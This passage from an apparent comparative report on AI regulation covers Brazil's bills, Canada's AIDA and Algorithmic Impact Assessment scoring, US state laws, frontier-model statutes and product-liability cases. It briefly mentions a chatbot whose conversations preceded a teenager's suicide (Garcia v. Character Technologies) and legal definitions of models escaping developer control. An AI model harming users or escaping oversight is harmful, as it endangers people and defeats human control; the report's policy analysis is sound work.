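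Mulholland's argument that Brazil is moving away from the European model of risk classes is only partly right. Brazil's bill, like EU law, still uses risk classes to decide what companies must do before release, and the EU's product liability rules apply whatever the class. Vietnam's strict liability for high-risk systems is closer to the jurists' proposal. There is also a reasonable case for relying on existing law. Mulholland cites the civil lawyers Gustavo Tepedino and Rodrigo da Guia Silva, who wrote in 2019 that new technological questions do not necessarily need new legal solutions. The case of the consumer with the defective robot probably supports their view, but the announcer had to go to an appeal court to get an expert to listen to the recordings.

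Industry obtained other concessions. Brasil de Fato reported before the Senate vote that the CNI, Google and Meta were resisting the bill. The committee then dropped a rule that would have required developers of generative AI to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before commercial release. That rule applied whether or not a system had a listed use, so its removal leaves a gap for general-purpose chatbots. Senator Marcos Rogério called the remaining protections for workers excessively bureaucratic, but his proposal to delete them failed. In the end, the banking federation Febraban, the São Paulo industry federation FIESP and the civil society coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede all supported the committee's text.

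That agreement did not end the complaints. Jornal Empresas & Negócios warned in May 2026 that the bill could undermine the legal predictability it is meant to provide if the Chamber kept it unchanged. The Brazilian lawyers' institute IAB had called the July 2024 version extremely complex and argued that the law should regulate uses of AI through general principles. On the other side, Coalizão Direitos na Rede argued in its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) that developers must address discrimination from the design stage, because AI would otherwise reproduce existing social inequalities. General principles alone would make it harder for a rejected job applicant to show which duty an employer had broken. The complaint about unpredictability is strongest on liability, but much of the uncertainty there comes from the solution industry preferred.

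### Bill 762/2026 and compulsory certification

Bill 762/2026 would require certification of "high-impact or critical" AI systems before they operate. This would address a weakness of Bill 2338, under which companies write their own impact assessments and regulators may see them only later. But it would delay useful systems if Brazil had too few qualified certifiers. Vietnam already has too few, even though it requires certification for only six kinds of system.

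Congress would have to decide how the two bills fit together. If "high-impact or critical" covered the same systems as "high-risk", every company that screens job applicants with AI would need certified software. A narrower definition could require certification only for systems that can injure many people, such as those controlling electricity or traffic, and regulate hiring software through impact assessments and individual complaints.

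In June 2026, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a third bill, on the rights of AI consumers. According to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), the bill includes human review of automated decisions and audits against discrimination. Both provisions overlap with Bill 2338, so a bank could end up with two procedures for reviewing the same refused loan.

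## Canada: a scored assessment in force and a high-impact bill that lapsed

Canada's government introduced a bill on high-impact AI in June 2022, two years before the EU adopted its AI Act. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was the third part of Bill C-27, which also contained a new privacy law. The bill went to a House of Commons committee in April 2023 but lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025 (openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022)). Canada does require an assessment in advance, using a scored questionnaire, but this applies to the federal government's own systems.

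### A category left to regulations

The Government of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022) defined a high-impact system as one that "meets the criteria for a high-impact system that are established in regulations", but no such regulations existed. One member of Parliament called the definition a tautology and asked when anyone would know what the bill meant (openparliament.ca). South Korea's lawmakers borrowed the term but listed the ten areas it covers in the statute itself.

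In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the committee a set of amendments with a commentary by the department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023). These proposed seven classes of high-impact use:

- employment decisions, from recruitment to dismissal
- decisions on whether to provide a service to someone, at what cost and in what order
- biometric identification without consent, and biometric assessment of behaviour or state of mind
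- moderation and ranking of online content
- health care and emergency services
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about individuals
- police work

The second class is broad enough to cover loans and insurance prices, which would have avoided the doubts Korean lawyers have about insurance. The fourth covers the recommendation systems that Brazil's bill largely leaves to other legislation. Software that decides who sees a doctor first in an emergency ward would have been high-impact, but the hospital's scan reader would not, because the fifth class excluded medical devices, which Canada's health ministry already assesses before sale.

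Human review did not take a system out of these classes. The department instead expected the duties to vary with the risk, so a low-risk use within a class would need little mitigation. The cabinet could have added, changed or removed classes by regulation, after considering the severity of possible harm, its effect on human rights and whether other laws already covered it.

### Duties before release, and penalties

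The original bill would have required companies to assess whether their systems were high-impact, reduce and monitor the risks, keep records and publish a plain-language description. The amendments added detail. Before a system's first release, the company making it available would have had to assess the harm that intended and reasonably foreseeable uses could cause, take measures against that harm and test whether the measures worked. It would also have had to build in human oversight, make sure the system performed reliably in unusual conditions, and write a manual for its operators.

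Nobody outside the company had to check this work. For general-purpose systems, however, the amendments required a qualified third party to assess compliance before release. A chatbot's developer would therefore have needed an outside assessor even though the developer of software that rejects job applicants would not. The department justified separate rules for general-purpose systems by their broad risks to society, but that does not explain why hiring software did not need an assessor.

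The amendments were stricter about incidents. An operator that found its system had caused serious harm, or that its safeguards against such harm did not work, would have had to stop the system until it fixed the problem and send a report to an AI and Data Commissioner. This included near misses, so if triage software put a patient with a heart attack at the back of the queue and a nurse noticed in time, the operator might have had to switch the software off.

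The Commissioner was a response to criticism that, under the original bill, the minister would have enforced the rules while also promoting the industry. The amendments would have given the Commissioner power to enter premises and test systems, but kept the office inside the minister's department and left most orders to the minister. According to the Library of Parliament's summary of the bill, these included orders to stop the use of a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm.

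Breaches of the main duties would have carried fines of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was higher, unless the company proved due diligence. For the worst offences, such as recklessly deploying a system likely to cause serious injury, the maximum was C$25 million or 5% of revenue, and individuals could have faced up to five years in prison (JD Supra's *Canada*). AIDA counted economic loss as harm but gave victims no right to compensation, so they would have had to rely on existing law. Outside Quebec, that law generally requires anyone who has no contract with the seller to prove negligence.

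### What the government has proposed since

The government has not reintroduced AIDA. On 15 June 2026 it tabled Bill C-36, a privacy bill, which it presented as updating a law written before AI was widely used (Government of Canada, 2026). The law firm Fasken (2026) notes that the national AI strategy, published eleven days earlier, called for a new privacy law but conspicuously omitted AI legislation.

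Bill C-36 has no equivalent of AIDA, according to WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada’s Federal Private Sector Privacy Law*. It would require companies to explain automated predictions, recommendations and decisions that could significantly affect someone. This would help a borrower who was refused a loan, but it would not require the bank to test its software first. The bill would also let some victims of privacy breaches sue, through what Fasken calls an expanded private right of action. The bill was still pending on 19 September, when Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, expected the autumn session to decide its fate.

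The government has been more active abroad. It has joined an international AI safety declaration that Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* (2026) describes as toothless. On 3 December the AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for a global AI safety board to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). Neither step requires Canadian companies to assess their AI systems before release.

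### The directive that binds federal departments

AIDA would have regulated companies and exempted government institutions, which already had their own rules. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it starts using an automated decision system. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that oversees government administration.

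According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to about 97 institutions and covers the systems they developed or bought after 1 April 2020. It excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces and national security systems. A system is covered, whether or not it uses AI, if it helps an official decide about a person or business at any stage, even if it only summarises the file. A program that applies a legal age limit is not covered, because applying the limit requires no judgement.

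A federal department that uses AI to screen job applicants' résumés therefore has to complete the assessment, but a private employer using the same software does not, because the bill that would have covered that use lapsed.

The directive also requires a department that licenses proprietary software to keep the right to access and test it, including for court proceedings, and the right to let outside experts audit it. This will make it harder for a supplier to cite trade secrets to keep investigators away from software used to refuse someone a benefit.

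### How the questionnaire produces a level

The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The answers to the first group add up to a raw impact score, *R*, of at most 169. The others add up to a mitigation score, *M*, of at most 77. The current score, *S*, is

*S = R* if *M* is below 80% of 77, and *S = 0.85 R* otherwise.

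The department divides *S* by 169 to get a percentage, which determines the impact level. Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a department needs 62 mitigation points to earn the 15% deduction.

Suppose a department wants software to decide applications for a disability benefit, including refusals. It learns from past decisions and reads medical records. The department's answers produce these invented scores:

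| Area | Questions | Maximum score | Benefit software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 | 33 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 28 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **96** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Other risk-reducing measures | 37 | 67 | 55 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | **61** |

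The mitigation score is 79.2% of the maximum, just too low for the deduction. The current score remains 96, or 56.8% of 169, which puts the software in Level III. The 2023 version of the directive, which the Treasury Board has since amended, then sets the following requirements.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
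| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A person | A person |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The department cannot let the software refuse applicants as planned, because a person must make the final decision. The department must either have an outside expert, such as a university researcher or a specialist contractor, review the system and then publish the review or a summary, or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. It must tell applicants about the automation and explain each refusal. The deputy head, the department's most senior official, must approve the launch.

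If the department consulted one more group and gained one mitigation point, its total of 62 would earn the deduction. Its current score would fall to 81.6, or 48.3%, which is Level II. The software could then refuse applicants by itself, and the deputy head would not have to approve the software, even though the applicants and the consequences of a refusal would be the same.

### Publication and compliance

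Departments should complete the questionnaire twice, at the start of the design phase and again just before launch. They publish the second version, so outsiders see the result only after most of the money has been spent.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes an assessment of a tool for managing work on employment insurance claims. The tool has a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which puts it in Level I. Officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about it, but Level I requires no notice, so a client may not know there is a reason to ask.

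The scoring scale has changed. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had a maximum raw score of 126 and a maximum mitigation score of 46. A raw score of 70 was 56% of the maximum then and is 41% now, so points in old and new assessments are not directly comparable. The World Privacy Forum (2024), which studied these changes, reports that the officials in charge of the tool call it a work in progress.

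The directive's 2023 version requires each department to publish its own results but does not require anyone to publish a total or report on how complete the assessments are, so it is difficult to tell how many systems lack a required assessment. Official reviews show where staff saw problems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* examined peer review and the timing of publication, among other issues. The government amended the directive in April 2023 to strengthen transparency and accountability (Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*). Departments must now publish the assessment and the peer review before launch. A guide for peer reviewers followed in January 2025 (Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*).

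For the next review, staff proposed in November 2024 that a senior official in each department sign a report confirming compliance before launch, and that the Treasury Board Secretariat publish an annual summary (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*). The current instructions for the questionnaire refer to a reporting duty with the same number as the proposed one, so the government probably adopted the signed report in some form. Systems from before 24 June 2025 had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the amended directive, according to the technology company Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*.

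A department that ignores the directive faces administrative measures within government but no fine. A person who loses a benefit can use any existing appeal for that benefit, but the directive provides no compensation. The rules on automated decisions may later gain a firmer legal basis. Shadow AI Watch (2026) reports that the Treasury Board Secretariat held a consultation until July 2026 on writing duties for automated decisions into the Privacy Act, which covers more than 250 institutions. The Secretariat promised the findings for the winter of 2026–27.

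### Points and rights

A fixed questionnaire leaves officials less room to argue a system into a lighter class. A Canadian department has to answer the same 65 questions as every other department and publish its answers, whereas a provider in the EU judges for itself whether its system materially influences decisions. A disability group that disagrees with the benefit software's level can point to the answer it considers wrong and work out how much that answer affects the level. The method also costs little enough to use on ordinary administrative software, which no one would refer to a panel of human rights lawyers.

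The assessment adds points from different areas into one score, so a system that seriously affects people's rights can be placed in a lower level because its data are simple. Impact accounts for 52 of the 169 points, slightly fewer than data. A system with the highest possible scores for impact and type of decision has 60 points, or 36%. Unless it gets about 27 more from the other areas, it stays in Level II and may make decisions without a person involved. The directive describes the effects of Level III decisions as ongoing and difficult to reverse. Refusing someone a disability benefit fits that description well, but a system that does this can still be placed in Level II because the level depends on the score.

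The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer. On risk questions, this means an unknown risk counts as a low one. A department that has never examined its data for bias could get a lower raw score than one that has looked and found some. The department answering the questions usually wants to launch the system, so the rule gives it a reason not to look. Requiring the highest-scoring option for unknown risks would correct this incentive with almost no downside.

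It is sensible to reward consultation and good record-keeping because they make a system more trustworthy, but they are a weak reason to remove the person who makes the final decision. The government could keep the score for matters of degree, such as the amount of peer review and training, and require a human decision whenever a system can refuse an essential benefit or restrict someone's freedom. An official would then have to confirm each refusal by the benefit software, whether the software had 61 or 62 mitigation points.

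## United States: state laws and proposals for a national one

The United States has no general national law on AI. Federal agencies apply older laws in their own fields. The hospital's scan reader needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a medical device, and federal bans on job discrimination apply to an employer whether or not software ranks the applicants. But no federal statute requires the seller of hiring software to test it before release. Several states have passed their own AI laws, and since 2025 the federal government has repeatedly tried to override them.

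### Federal attempts to override state laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law. That takes a court ruling or an act of Congress that preempts, or displaces, state law.

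Members of Congress drafted several such acts in 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In exchange, large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A safety group thought this did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would probably have suspended California's law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, but not a law on how employers use hiring software.

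A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of that month, the bipartisan talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

State laws therefore still apply. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, although the new majority could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Bills that have not passed by January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

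### Colorado's link between assessment and liability

Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, came closer than any other American law to combining assessment and liability. It covered high-risk systems, meaning those that make a "consequential decision" or are a substantial factor in one. Such a decision significantly affects whether, or on what terms, someone gets education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

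Developers and deployers owed a duty of reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. An employer using hiring software would have needed a risk management programme and an impact assessment, repeated every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment had to cover the software's purpose, data and performance, the risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it. The developer had to supply the information the employer needed for the assessment.

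If a company met these requirements, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care. Colorado's presumption therefore helped companies, unlike the EU's presumptions, which help victims. The attorney general could rebut it, for instance by showing that the employer had ignored a bias against older applicants that its own assessment had found.

A rejected applicant could not have sued for a breach of the duty of care, since only the attorney general could enforce the Act. Penalties under the state's consumer protection law can reach $20,000 per violation, and each affected consumer can count as a separate violation, so a biased ranking of 500 applicants could have led to penalties of up to $10 million, all paid to the state. The Act also covered only discrimination, so a provider whose scan reader missed many tumours would not have breached the duty of care if the reader missed them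 equally often in every group of patients.

Even so, the design included a sensible incentive. A company that assessed its system honestly gained some legal protection, and its assessment would have given investigators the comparison between groups that an individual applicant cannot make. The weak point was the quality of the assessments, because no outside body had to check them and the presumption rewarded companies for completing the document even if they did it poorly.

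### What the 2026 session left

Colorado's 2024 Act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026), so its requirements will not be tested in practice. The legislature had already moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. xAI had challenged the 2024 Act in federal court, and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, had promised not to enforce it while the new legislation was pending (Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*).

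Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the repeal to worries about overregulation, reinforced by the Trump administration's campaign against state laws and the EU's delay of its own AI Act. A bipartisan committee recommended the changes. Colorado went further than the EU by dropping its assessments instead of delaying them.

Colorado's new law removes the old law's duty of care, risk management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general, according to the digital rights organisation EPIC (*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*). The new law applies to automated technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), companies must tell people about the technology, explain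 unfavourable results, let people correct their data and offer meaningful human review. The new law is broader in one respect, because it drops exemptions for some federally regulated companies.

These duties cover decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays them (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)). The attorney general must issue rules on the disclosures by the same date, so companies may not see the final details until they have to comply (Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*). As of early December 2026, neither the old law nor the new one applies.

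The replacement gives people rights after the software is used instead of requiring checks beforehand. This could still strengthen liability indirectly, because an applicant who receives a notice is more likely to sue. But an explanation of one rejection provides little evidence of discrimination. To show that the software treats older people worse, the applicant needs results for thousands of others, which the 2024 Act would have made the employer compile.

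### New York City's bias audits

New York City offers the best evidence of how a duty to assess hiring software works in practice. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool on them. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

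The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and racial or ethnic groups. Suppose it advances 200 of 400 men and 90 of 300 women. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, so women have an impact ratio of 30/50, or 0.6. Under federal employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.6 and continue to use the tool, though a rejected applicant could use the figure as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit.

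In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested the law from a job seeker's position by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the audits and notices. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that theirs are not covered. The city's rules apply only if the tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other criterion or overrides conclusions from other factors. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can therefore decide for itself that it needs no audit, without telling anyone. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

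Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that even-handed, but Wright and colleagues point out that employers' discretion could also explain the results, since an employer with a bad result has good reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool. A public register like the one the EU requires for exempted systems would at least show who had made that decision.

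The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline about hiring tools, operators misdirected three quarters of the calls. The department had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed, but the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

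Complaints were unlikely to reveal much because so few employers posted a notice. Colorado's new law will face the same problem because it also begins with a notice from the company.

### The frontier-model laws

Laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to developers of the largest general-purpose models and address catastrophic risks rather than individual decisions. Lawmakers took this approach after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability.

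California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold South Korea uses. Its main duties apply to developers of these models that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act originally differed, but an amendment in March 2026 brought it "neatly into alignment" with California's law, according to IAPP's *The New Frontier*.

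| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Supervising body | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
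| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* finds that the two laws have largely the same scope. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) consider the laws' convergence more important than their remaining differences. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, another transparency law for frontier developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

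Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, which results would lead it to add safeguards, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects the model from theft. Before or when it releases a new model, it must publish a report with a summary of its risk assessment. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally. According to Center Forward (2026), the law also protects whistleblowers who work for AI developers.

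The developer decides what its framework says under these headings, and the attorney general can sue it for breaking its own promises. A company that promises to delay release after a bad test result can face a penalty if it releases anyway, while one that promises only to "consider" the result runs a much lower risk of a penalty. No outside party has to test the model, and no official has to approve its release. A $1 million penalty is only 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue at which the main duties begin, while the EU can fine a provider of high-risk AI 3% of its turnover.

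SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of the listed ways: by helping someone make weapons of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control. Suppose a general-purpose model drafts radiology reports in 500 hospitals and leaves out tumours, so that 60 patients start treatment too late and are seriously injured. The law would not apply, because each injury is a separate incident and none happened in a listed way. It also would not apply if the same model cost 100,000 job applicants $11,000 each, even though the total exceeds $1 billion.

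*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the logic of SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Rules written too early may lock in bad policies, while waiting exposes the public to serious risks. The law therefore lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies ways to check it. The evidence should then inform stricter rules.

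That is a reasonable first step as long as the checking happens. Ziosi concedes that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Much depends on seemingly administrative choices, such as how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. One of the report's contributors has since joined the Californian office that supervises SB 53, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group now works for OpenAI.

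These laws leave compensation to the ordinary courts. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so a person injured by a frontier model has to sue under general state law. The published frameworks could help that person, because a jury deciding whether a developer was careless would probably consider any precautions it had announced but not taken.

### Proposals for outside testing and power to block a release

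The federal proposals of 2026 go further on testing than the state laws. In July, Obernolte and his colleagues introduced their ideas as the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The Senate draft that Stan describes would have added a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. In October, Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)).

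Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has been lobbying for its own version. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for transparency laws since 2025 and supported all three state laws. In an essay released with a legislative proposal in June 2026, he called for binding regulation like aviation's (Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*). An outside body would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model with unacceptable risks.

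In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. A judge in Washington would order the halt, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The bill would also preempt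 some state AI laws.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft represents the proposals the company has advocated since June. The draft nevertheless seems narrower than the comparison with aviation suggests. An aircraft manufacturer may not sell a new model until the regulator has certified it as safe, whereas the draft lets a developer release an AI model whose safety is in doubt unless the government proves a catastrophic danger. The draft also does not include automated research, the fourth risk in Amodei's essay, among the grounds for a halt.

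The thresholds come from SB 53, where they determine what a company must write about. In a rule for stopping a release, they instead help determine whether a model can be released. Suppose evaluators think there is a 2% chance that a model will help someone cause an epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The expected toll is 2,000 deaths, far above the threshold of 50, but a judge might well decide that a 2% chance is not "imminent". A rule based on both probability and scale would handle this case better than one based on a fixed number of victims.

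The developers may pay the evaluators, provided that the fee does not depend on the results. Manufacturers in the EU likewise pay the notified bodies that assess their products. This gives an evaluator a reason to please the developer, who will choose next year's evaluator. Assignment by the Commerce Department would remove that reason, but registration alone would not.

### The November essay and the charge of regulatory capture

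In September, Amodei called for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that precautions could keep up (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). At the end of November, he set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic has already voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators.

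The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX welcomed the September essay, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for the November proposals outside Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raised a related objection from the other side of politics. Karpf agrees that competition pushes AI companies to be reckless and wants regulation, but does not want the industry to write it. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed that all AI companies slow down.

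The word "capture" covers two complaints. The first is that costly rules keep out competitors. A compute threshold partly answers this, because a start-up that builds hiring software on someone else's model would have no duties. The rules could still hurt a company that is trying to catch up with the leaders and has just crossed the threshold. The second complaint is that a mild federal law would protect developers from stricter ones. The October draft is more vulnerable to this complaint because it sets a very high bar for government action and preempts state laws. Amodei's motives matter less here than the trade of federal rules for preemption. Congress could adopt the outside tests and leave the states free to do more.

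Unlike these proposals, the AI LEAD Act is mainly about compensation. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue their developers in federal court.

### Product liability in American courts

For now, victims rely on state law, which recognises three kinds of product defect: manufacturing errors, unsafe designs and inadequate warnings. For a design defect, many states require the victim to show that a safer alternative was feasible. If the scan reader missed a patient's tumour, the patient would need experts to show this. The patient would have no presumption like the EU's for cases that are excessively difficult to prove. However, the patient could use pre-trial discovery, which gives each side extensive access to the other's documents and witnesses.

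It is unclear whether product liability law covers software, because courts traditionally applied it to physical goods. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, and a chatbot's developer can make the same argument about the chatbot's answers.

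In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the developer of a chatbot service after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024 following months of intense conversations with characters on its app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of effective age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

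This distinction is useful but hard to apply to a language model, whose design determines what it writes. If a chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a drug, a lawyer can blame either the design, for lacking a safety filter, or the idea expressed in the recommendation. Higher courts might have clarified the distinction, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling remains one trial judge's decision on whether a case could proceed.

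*Benavides v. Tesla* reached a verdict. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver reached for a dropped phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside a parked car. Tesla blamed the driver alone. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot should not have worked on a road it was not designed for, and that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. Their expert recovered crash data that Tesla had said it could not find.

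In August 2025 the jury put the damage at $129 million and assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to the driver. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a loss. Tesla said it would appeal. The driver's error did not free Tesla from liability, but under Florida law it reduced the compensation Tesla owed. Under the EU's product liability directive, a victim could claim full compensation from the manufacturer but not punitive damages.

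Approval before release can remove the right to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law bars most state claims about the safety of a medical device that has passed the FDA's full approval process. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed such claims where the FDA had only found a device substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Most AI diagnostic software takes this lighter route, so the patient with the missed tumour could probably sue. If the software that read the scan had gone through full approval, the patient might have no claim against its manufacturer. In the EU, passing an assessment does not protect the provider from liability.

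The rejected job applicant has to rely on discrimination law, where the leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's recruitment software and was rejected each time. Workday argued that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the screening to it, as Mobley alleged. In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The applicants still have to prove that the software disadvantaged them, but they can share the cost of the statistical analysis.

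## Japan and Taiwan: framework laws without a general duty to assess

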